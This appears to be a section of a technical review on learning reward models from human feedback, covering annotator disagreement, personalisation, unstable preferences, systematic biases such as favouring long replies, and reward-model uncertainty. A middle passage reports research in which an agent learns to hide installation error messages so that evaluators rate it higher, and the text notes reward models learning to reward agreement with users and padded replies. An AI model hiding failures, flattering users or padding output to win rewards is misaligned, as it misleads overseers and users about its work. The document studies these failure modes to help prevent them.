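Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a data set in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion applied. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies explain. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data. It was only 0.53 for a model trained on both, which showed that the method had detected a missing variable.

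They also checked how often reward models scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model, which gave each reply a distribution over discrete scores, did so 32.1% of the time when they used the average score, but only 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile, a more pessimistic score. With the pessimistic score, the distributional model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts stayed at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

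Zhang and colleagues improved the method by learning from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences, and by accounting for people's tendency to judge similar replies similarly. They measured how well each model could identify pairs of replies that strongly divided annotators, using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed (chance is 0.5). On MultiPref, their model scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, and the two were about equally accurate at predicting preferences (66.4% and 66.3%). A model trained with the original loss scored 0.549, but its accuracy was only 53.3%.

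On HelpSteer2, the best detector of disagreement was a model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.648, about 0.16 higher than the single-score models. But it still ranks pairs of examples in the wrong order about a third of the time, so it can't replace asking several people.

*Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024) also treats the variation caused by people's different backgrounds as inherent randomness, and trains a policy to avoid outcomes where this variation is large. This makes sense if a divisive outcome could be dangerous and the system can't find out whom it is serving. It makes less sense for short and long replies, where a cautious policy might avoid both A and B in favour of a reply that nobody minds, even though everyone strongly likes one of the two.

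### Reward models for individual people

The alternative is to learn a reward for each person. Training a separate reward model for everyone would take far too many answers, so most methods assume that people care about the same features but weight them differently:

reward for a person = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

A neural network learns the features f, which might represent brevity or formality, from many people's answers. The developer then only has to estimate the weights w for a new person.

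This changes which data are useful. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a reward model's average loss in training can be from its loss on the whole population. With a large number of people m, each giving n answers, the limit is roughly proportional to

√( (W/n + B) / m )

Here W is the variance of the loss within one person's answers, averaged over people, and B is the variance across people of each person's average loss. More answers per person reduce W/n but do not change B, so only adding more people reduces both.

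The same formula gives the standard error of the share of A answers in the two-group example, where W is 0.105 and B is 0.139. One answer each from 100 people gives a standard error of 0.05. Ten answers each from ten people, also 100 in total, give a standard error of 0.12, and unlimited answers from those ten people would leave it at 0.12. This is why Barreto and colleagues find that, for a fixed budget, the limit is lowest with one answer per person. But one answer gives very little information about that person's own weights, so a personalised model needs many people to learn the features and several answers from each person it serves.

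The number of answers a model needs to adapt to a new user depends heavily on whether the users are real or simulated. In the main experiments by Barreto and colleagues, simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text and always chose accordingly. With ten answers from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. About 30 answers were enough for the model to adapt well, and further answers helped only slightly.

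Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learned the features from simulated users but tested them on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of replies. In 15 more comparisons, the volunteers preferred a personalised reply to GPT-4o's default reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't test replies personalised for somebody else, so some of the changes may have been ones that everyone would like. The researchers relied mostly on simulated preferences because few data sets have many real people judging the same replies.

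Results on real preference data are weaker. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each person's tastes as a probability distribution that narrows as the person gives more answers. On simulated people with very diverse tastes, the method was 95.3% accurate, compared with 90.4% for a reward model that ignored who was answering. On PRISM's scores from real people, the figures were 61.8% and 60.1%. The method also beat the other personalised models on PRISM with one to nine answers per new person. The average error of its predicted probabilities on PRISM fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points, a larger improvement than in its accuracy.

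Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no reliable benefit from personalisation. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then measured how much accuracy changed when they removed the personal part. For 200 people from the Community Alignment data set, with a median of 225 comparisons each, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Personal weights gave no gain even for people with more than 200 comparisons. For 60 people not in the training data, personal weights learned from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons were never more accurate than the shared weights, and those learned from 5 were about one percentage point less accurate.

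The method can find personal preferences when they exist. On synthetic people, a person's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's. Accuracy on the PRISM data rose from 54% to 83% after an artificial preference was added, with two groups wanting opposite things.

They also found that a bug had inflated the published accuracy of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code stored chosen replies as plain text but rejected replies as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

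An important limitation of the null result is that Eldagla and colleagues fitted the weights to features from an existing reward model, which had learned them without distinguishing between people. Barreto and colleagues had found that personal weights on features of this kind didn't help even with simulated users who definitely differed, whereas features learned using users' identities did. The artificial preference added to PRISM doesn't rule out this problem, because it was inserted directly into the features. Real differences in taste may depend on something those features don't capture. People may also have fewer stable preferences than personalisation methods assume.

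### Answers without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. They distinguish four types of response:

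- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to say something. It carries no information about the person's values.
- A constructed preference is a judgement that the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant at that moment. It carries some information but may change with the wording or the occasion.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the task, such as a confusing question or an annotator who didn't read the reply.
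- A genuine preference is a real attitude. It should be stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and should fit the person's related views, although some genuine preferences are not yet fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of an annotator's consistency: having them judge the same item at different times, judge items with the same meaning but different wording, see the two replies in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value. For a choice between two replies, the first check measures the share of repeated items on which the annotator gives the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a share near 50% as a likely sign of non-attitudes. But someone who picks A 70% of the time because of a mild preference would repeat their answer only 58% of the time, and someone who finds the replies equal would do so 50% of the time. Low consistency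 therefore doesn't show whether an annotator lacks a view or just doesn't have a strong one.

Annotators can each answer consistently and still interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their answers may seem to reflect different values when they are answering different questions. Clarifying the question would fix this, whereas personalisation would preserve the misunderstanding.

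The researchers sorted the 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM into these types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about whether one may bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
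| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

They report that content type strongly predicted the category, and that inconsistent scores for greetings and other generic messages were always non-attitudes. This result is partly circular, because they also used content to decide whether a preference was plausible. The low score for the geocache answer might equally have been a slip. The examples show large inconsistencies, but the labels are informed guesses about their causes.

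The second data set, PluriHarms, has people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts rated by the same person and found seven pairs, rated by 100 people. In three pairs, the prompts had the same meaning in different words, but a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of the time people rated it more than 15 points lower than the milder one. These rates come from only seven pairs, so they may not hold for other prompts.

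Less consistent annotators had a strong tendency to give lower harm ratings. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from small groups, which are typical of preference data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't have screened these people out in advance.

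The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the correlation. Removing inconsistent people may therefore also remove lenient people with sincere views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the data.

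### What there is to learn when preferences are unstable

If someone has no stable preference between A and B, it isn't obvious what the reward model should estimate. One answer comes from the random-utility model, which is standard in economics and psychology and assumes that the value a person places on each option varies from one occasion to the next. The reward model can then estimate the person's probability of choosing A, which is a stable fact about them even if no single choice is. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, with a Δ of 1.1, and enough answers from a representative mix of contexts will reveal this.

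Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the model doesn't separate them from non-attitudes or from answers that follow irrelevant features, such as the order of the replies. They raise a similar objection to the suggestion that richer noise models could solve the problem, for example by giving every annotator and item its own parameters. In their view, a developer should discard non-attitudes but fix questions that led people to answer based on irrelevant features.

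Non-attitudes may do less harm in comparisons than this suggests. A person with no view who answers at random picks A half the time, which gives a Δ of zero, just as real indifference would. Like flipped labels, such answers weaken the pooled preference but don't reverse it. Ratings are more vulnerable because they have no automatic neutral point. If people without a view tend to give low harm scores, they pull the average down, and collecting more ratings will not correct this.

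Answers that depend on wording are a problem in both formats. Suppose a person picks the short reply A 90% of the time when asked which reply is more convenient, and 30% of the time when asked which is more thorough. The first wording gives a Δ of 2.2 and the second a Δ of −0.85. If both wordings are used equally often, the person picks A 60% of the time, which gives a Δ of 0.41. This resembles the example of two groups at the start, except that one person has both sets of tastes. Recording the wording of each question therefore helps to separate them, since the person's identity is the same in both cases.

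Each of these three estimates becomes more precise with more answers, but none of them is the person's true Δ in general. The developer could use the mixture if the system's users will care about convenience and thoroughness about equally often. The developer could also give special weight to one setting, such as one where people read both replies carefully and hear the case for each before answering. That might help the person form a stable preference, although the procedure would have partly created it. A third option is to leave the reward undecided and have the system ask what the user needs this time. More feedback can inform this choice, for example by showing how much answers change between settings, but the developer still has to decide which setting counts.

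## Consistent errors that more answers do not correct

Annotators can agree with each other, repeat their answers reliably and still be wrong. An annotator who prefers long replies even when they are no better will probably do so again, and other annotators probably share the preference. Averaging more answers lowers the reward model's estimated uncertainty without correcting this kind of error.

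### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose someone asks a factual question and gets a short correct reply and a long wrong one. The true reward difference Δ (correct minus wrong) is 0.6, so people should pick the correct reply 65% of the time. But length adds 1.0 to the long reply's appeal, so people answer as if Δ were 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and pick the correct reply only 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any such bonus for length would make people pick the correct reply less often.

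| Answers collected | Typical estimate of Δ | Standard error | Chance that most answers favour the correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.4 | 0.41 | about 15% |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.20 | about 2% |
| 10,000 | −0.4 | 0.02 | practically zero |

After 10,000 answers, the estimate is about 20 standard errors on the wrong side of zero, whereas a small sample had some chance of ranking the replies correctly by luck. The estimate's typical distance from the true value, which combines the standard error with the consistent error, falls only from 1.08 after 25 answers to 1.00 after 10,000.

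Spreading the answers over new pairs doesn't help if length has the same effect on every pair. The reward model learns from pairs of equally accurate replies that the extra length is worth 1.0, and from pairs of equally long replies that accuracy is worth 0.6. It will therefore score long wrong replies above short correct ones, even on questions that no annotator has seen, and a policy trained on its scores will learn to write long replies.

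### What the reward model converges on

As answers accumulate, the average loss of any candidate reward function approaches the entropy of people's answers plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the candidate's predicted choice probabilities are from people's actual ones. The entropy is the same for every candidate, so training can lower only the KL divergence. Training therefore converges on the reward function that best fits the answers under the assumed model of human choice. If that model is wrong (statisticians call it misspecified), the best-fitting reward function is generally not the true one.

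In the example, the average loss is 0.67 at Δ = −0.4 and 0.80 at the true value of 0.6. The true value fits even worse than a coin toss, which gives 0.69. Testing on held-out answers from the same people would also favour the wrong reward model, because it predicts 60% of their choices correctly, compared with 40% for a model with the true ranking.

Measures of epistemic uncertainty do not reveal this error either. The posterior, the probability distribution over possible rewards given the answers, narrows around −0.4. Several reward models trained on the same answers also give estimates near −0.4, so the estimates differ little. Both measures correctly show that little is left to learn about how people answer this question, but neither accounts for the possibility that the answers misrepresent what people want. The predictions are also well calibrated, since the model predicts 40% and people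 pick the correct reply 40% of the time.

### Wrong models of human choice

Besides overlooking an influence on people's answers, as in the length example, developers can be wrong about what people are comparing. Most methods assume that people compare short clips of a robot or a game by adding up the reward within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they judge by regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. In one of its examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened to it yet, but the second has lower regret, and most viewers would probably prefer it.

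The researchers tested both assumptions on a delivery game whose rewards they had explained to players in dollars. Fifty people gave 1,812 usable preferences. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With small training sets, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large ones, both models always did, even though the summed-reward model predicted answers less accurately. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model. Without that batch, its policies did worse than moving at random.

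*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by summed reward. The two formulas have the same form, so what the developer takes for an action's reward is its "optimal advantage", which is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. An agent that maximises the exact values still acts well in the environment where people gave the feedback. But the values measure mistakes in that environment, so an agent using them may choose badly if, say, a road closes and a different route becomes best.

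Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a wider range of errors, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Their simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, overoptimism, and too much confidence that they could control events. The learner used their actions, rather than comparisons, to update its probabilities for the possible rewards. When it treated biased people as rational apart from random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable, and seeing the same choice again would make it more confident.

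The learner often didn't need an exact model of the bias to do better than a learner that assumed noisy rationality. In many cases, it was enough to know the type of bias but not its strength, or to model short-sightedness with the wrong formula.

Consistent errors can even make behaviour more informative, provided the learner has a reasonably accurate model of them. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, fully identifying the reward would take 1.39 units of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four rewards, so their behaviour gave only 0.004 units. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead gave 0.70 units, because they left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed.

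In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how accurate the model of the person has to be. They first prove that in tasks with continuous actions, for any data set and any assumed model, the person's true behaviour can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still make the inferred reward badly wrong. The proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do.

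Their second result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence

The KL divergence is between the person's true behaviour and what the assumed model predicts for the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. In the example of the two replies, the KL divergence is 0.123 and c is about 0.23, so the formula allows a squared error of up to 1.08. The actual squared error is 1.00, which is close to this bound. The bound doesn't depend on the number of answers, and only a better model of the person lowers it.

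The bound requires that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as that reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it. In their experiments, though, the reward error shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. One experiment used a policy trained to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were near-optimal pilots would therefore misjudge where they wanted to land.

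These experiments mostly concern demonstrations in small simulated worlds, and the simulated biases may differ from those of real annotators. Lindner and El-Assady make a similar criticism of the *B-Pref* benchmark. The benchmark simulates short-sighted teachers, but neither human data nor the literature on cognitive biases supports the details of how it models them.

### Outputs that people cannot fully see

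A person may have sound preferences and choose sensibly but see only part of what the AI system did. In an early experiment, evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a person sees an observation such as a log file, forms beliefs about what happened, and compares outputs by their expected value under those beliefs. The paper proves that if the same events always produce the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy that looks best to this person.

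One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that installation succeeds half the time and that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The user therefore gives an empty log an expected value of −0.6.

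| Policy | True average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Try and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Standard RLHF would select a policy that hides errors, and more comparisons would only reinforce this. Showing errors would look better to the user only if they were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. People overestimate the policy more than they would the best policy, so it looks better. The opposite fault, overjustification, happens when people are too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the user assumes that no message means the agent skipped it, the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues prove that if standard RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal,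 and no truly optimal policy looks best, the chosen policy must have at least one of these faults.

If the developer knows what people believe when they see each observation, the loss can account for those beliefs. In four test cases with simulated people, the standard method never found the best policy and the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, because the answers still left several rewards possible. They also prove that when the answers determine the reward, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. However, a developer would rarely know what people believe about thousands of lines of logs, and those beliefs differ from person to person.

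### Tastes for length, confidence and agreement

Text can mislead people even when they see all of it, because they can read a claim without checking it. Metz and colleagues list a bias towards long or expert-seeming outputs as especially prominent with language models. Length can be useful, so preferring longer outputs is an error only when people reward length more than they would endorse after checking the content.

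The available measurements often do not separate these two cases. In the 2025 study of disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, verbosity was the most common cause. Length clearly affects judgements, but annotators disagreed on those pairs, so some may have preferred the shorter reply. To measure a consistent error, researchers would have to vary the length while keeping the useful content the same.

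The 2025 fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues are better evidence on confident-looking text. People became less accurate when they saw the AI fact-checker's wrong verdicts with its reasoning, so an authoritative explanation can lead many people to the same mistake.

The same experiments suggest that people shared errors even without this help. Taking the majority vote of about five ratings raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. If each rater had had an independent 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that there were some sentences that most people got wrong. If so, adding raters would make the majority more likely to be wrong on those sentences.

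Users' preference for agreement is harder to notice because the favoured answer varies with the user. Suppose some users believe the right dose of a medicine is 5 mg, others believe it is 50 mg, and each prefers the reply that confirms their belief. Their errors about the dose point in opposite directions and may partly cancel, but all of these users reward agreement. If prompts reveal what the user believes, a reward model can learn to give high scores to replies that agree with the user, and data from more users will strengthen this tendency.

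Annotators also shift their answers deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the developer wants to learn what people like or what they think an AI system should do.

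Some consistent errors disappear in comparisons. Metz and colleagues note that people tend to give more positive than negative ratings. If someone adds two points to every rating, the difference between two replies stays the same. Developers can also remove most of the effect of favouring whichever reply comes first by showing each reply first half the time. If this habit adds 0.3 to the first reply and the true Δ is 0.85, the estimate is then 0.83, because the errors point in both directions and nearly cancel. Changing the order can't remove a preference for longer replies, because length is part of the reply itself.

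### Can behaviour separate values from errors?

If the developer knew that length was worthless, correcting the estimate would be easy: add 1.0 to −0.4. But people's choices don't show whether they mistakenly favour length or really value it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can settle such questions by itself. Their argument has five steps:

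1. Behaviour results from a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.
2. Suppose an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then has nothing to add.
3. Any reward function fits this behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.
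4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do and never make mistakes. A third reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite of what we think and always fails to get it.
5. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

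The fourth step measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program. Reversing the reward and the planner also adds only a few lines, so a sensible explanation and its reversal are about equally simple. These comparisons depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

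The fifth step is a plausible but unproved conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that people's judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the questions come in a different order. Behaviour alone wouldn't determine which of these judgements to adopt. Even if the fifth step fails, the reversed explanation is enough to rule out simplicity as a criterion.

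Asking people what they really want doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Someone who says "I shouldn't have picked the long one" may be reporting an error or trying to please the interviewer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls a bet. She may think she has the better hand and want to win money, or think she has the worse one and want to flatter her opponent by losing. The way she reached her decision might reveal her motive, for instance if she calculated the odds from the cards. But even an observer who could see her thoughts would still need to know what they meant.

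The main reply is that a few modest assumptions about rewards and planners would let a learner infer the rest from enough data, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope. They note that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. The results from Chan and colleagues and Hong and colleagues support this reply, because an approximately correct model of the person was often good enough. But the learner still needs a way to get that model, and according to Hong and colleagues, a 2019 study that tried to learn general biases from behaviour across similar tasks concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

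Assuming that people choose what they prefer more often than not is enough to reject absurd explanations, such as that they want the opposite of everything they choose. But in the example of the two replies, people pick the long wrong one 60% of the time, so under the same assumption their error counts as a preference. Correcting for length requires a more specific assumption, such as that an accurate answer is worth more than extra words. Most people would accept this, but it is a judgement about what counts as an error, which more comparisons can't provide.

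### Data that can correct the error

With such an assumption, a small amount of the right data can correct an error that 10,000 ordinary answers could not. Suppose the developer takes accurate replies, pads them with text that adds nothing, and asks people to compare the padded and original versions. If people had no preference for length, they would pick each version equally often. If they pick the padded one 73% of the time, length adds 1.0 to its appeal. With 400 answers, the standard error of this figure is 0.11. Adding the 1.0 to the earlier estimate gives a corrected Δ of 0.6, which has the right sign. Its standard error is still about 0.11, so it is roughly five standard errors from zero. Nearly all the remaining random error comes from the 400 answers, so any further budget should go to collecting more of them.

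Metz and colleagues propose the general version of this method. The developer estimates the bias by comparing people's feedback with known correct labels on a reference set, then corrects new feedback by that amount. This works only if the bias is similar on the reference items and the new ones. If extra length adds only 0.3 to a reply's appeal on reference items about obvious facts, but 1.0 on difficult questions, the corrected estimate is still −0.1 and the wrong reply stays ahead.

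When ordinary annotators make mistakes on factual questions because they lack knowledge or can't see what happened, the best remedy is to have experts check which reply is right. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. They also suggest letting people question the AI system about what they couldn't see, although getting reliable answers is an unsolved problem. Experts may share other people's taste for long or confident replies, so it is safer to ask them whether specific claims are true than which reply they prefer.

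Adding a different kind of feedback helps if its errors are different. Metz and colleagues suggest combining several sources to correct the biases of each. An annotator who prefers long replies in comparisons may delete half the text when asked to edit one. This conflict would reveal a problem that neither source shows alone, though not which source to believe. If annotators favored length in both tasks, the two sources would share the same error and there would be no conflict to notice.

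Developers can also change how people answer so that the assumed model of choice becomes more accurate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in tasks where people compared short sequences of actions. They showed some participants each sequence's summed reward or regret, trained others to judge by one of these quantities, and for others changed only the wording of the question. Showing the quantities and training people both brought answers close to whichever model the researchers were targeting. Showing the quantities requires knowing the true reward, so it only demonstrates what is possible. Developers can use training in practice, but when people had to apply it to a new task, their answers no longer followed one of the two models at all, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question takes much less effort, but its effect was significant only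 for some models in some settings.

These interventions aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They were not designed to remove a taste for length, but a developer could try something similar by asking annotators to check each claim before choosing, or by asking separately about accuracy and style. But instructions can introduce new consistent errors. If annotators learn to treat every long reply as padded, they will reject useful detail as reliably as they once rewarded empty text, and the reward model will predict those choices with equal confidence.

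## The reward model's own uncertainty

When people share a taste for long replies, more answers make a reward model confident about the wrong Δ. A reward model can also be uncertain because the answers collected so far fit many reward functions about equally well. The spread of the posterior over these functions is the model's epistemic uncertainty. More feedback reduces it only if the new comparisons help distinguish between these functions, and no number of comparisons can resolve some of the differences between them.

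### How answers narrow the posterior

The calculation is easiest for a linear reward. Suppose a reply's score is a weighted sum of two features, its accuracy and its length:

score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

The developer has to learn the weights. For a comparison, z is the pair of feature differences (A minus B), so Δ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. Before anyone gives feedback, we assume that each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, called the prior. With λ = 1, each weight probably lies between −2 and 2.

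Each answer pushes Δ up or down with a gradient of one minus the predicted probability of that answer. What narrows the posterior is how fast this gradient changes as Δ changes. The rate is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking A, and it is the same whichever reply the person picks. Adding up the contributions of all comparisons and of the prior gives

H = Σ p(1 − p) zz′ + λI

Here zz′ is the table of products of the feature differences, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution with curvature H at its peak. For a new comparison with feature differences z, this gives

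variance of Δ = z′H⁻¹z

Now let λ be 1, and suppose people judge 1,000 pairs of replies in which A is one unit more accurate than B and equally long. They pick A 70% of the time, so each comparison adds 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 to the accuracy entry of H. That entry rises from 1 to 211, and the variance of w₁ falls to 1/211, or about 0.005. The length entry stays at 1, and so does the variance of w₂. For two new replies that differ only by one unit of accuracy, the 95% interval for the chance of picking the more accurate one runs from 67% to 73%. For two that differ only by one unit of length, the interval for picking the longer one runs from 12% to 88%, and more comparisons between equally long replies would not narrow it.

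People's choices enter H only through p(1 − p), so H measures how much testing has been done, not whether people answered well. Comparisons in which people strongly favor one option contribute less to H. If Δ were 4 instead of 0.85, each comparison would contribute 0.018, and the variance after 1,000 comparisons would be 0.054, about eleven times as large as with Δ = 0.85.

### The square-root rate

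Once the data outweigh the prior, the variance in a tested direction is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. In the example, the standard deviation of w₁ is 0.07 after 1,000 comparisons, 0.03 after 4,000 and 0.007 after 100,000.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove this rate for linear rewards when the features are known, bounded and fixed in number, the answers are independent and follow the assumed model of choice, and the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. The example doesn't meet the last condition, because nobody tested length. Ordinary reward models don't meet the condition on features, because training changes the features as well as the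 weights. The square-root rate is therefore a good guide for a last layer trained on top of a frozen network, but only a rule of thumb when the whole network is trained.

Liu and colleagues also study best-of-N selection that picks the reply with the highest lower confidence bound. This method's loss in reward compared with always picking the best candidate shrinks at the same rate. The loss depends on how well the comparisons cover the best replies, and poor coverage of bad replies does little harm. However, the developer has to cover the best replies without knowing in advance which ones they are.

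### Behaviour that the comparisons never covered

A reward model can remain uncertain about a kind of pair that people never judged, even when every feature varies in the data. Suppose that in all 1,000 pairs the more accurate reply is also one unit longer, and people again pick it 70% of the time. The table gives the variance of Δ for four kinds of new comparison, with all differences equal to one unit.

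| New comparison | No feedback | 1,000 pairs that differ only in accuracy | 1,000 pairs in which the more accurate reply is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply is more accurate | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| One reply is longer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One reply is more accurate and longer | 2 | 1.005 | 0.005 |
| One reply is more accurate, the other longer | 2 | 1.005 | 2 |

In the last column, the 1,000 answers show how much people value accuracy and length together, but not how much they value each one. A choice between a short correct reply and a long wrong one would show whether the policy should pad its replies, but these answers leave the variance for that choice at its starting value of 2. A hundred such comparisons would reduce it to about 0.04 if people's choices were close to even.

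Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source doesn't reveal the gap, because those pairs have the same pattern. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5 language models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They pretrained five copies of each size with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 new summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as the researchers trained a policy on one of the reward models. These models are small by current standards, though the gap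 persisted at the largest size.

### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

People usually compare two replies to the same prompt, and some of the reward model's uncertainty can't be reduced by more comparisons of this kind. The probabilities of their choices don't change if the model adds 10 to both scores for one prompt and subtracts 3 from both for another. In the linear calculation, a feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both replies, so it drops out of z, and its entry in H stays at λ however many comparisons people make.

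Uncertainty about how answers to different questions compare is still a lack of knowledge, since a person may well be happier with the answers to one question than with the answers to another. More comparisons between answers to the same question don't reduce this uncertainty, but a different kind of feedback could, such as a rating of each answer or a comparison between answers to different questions.

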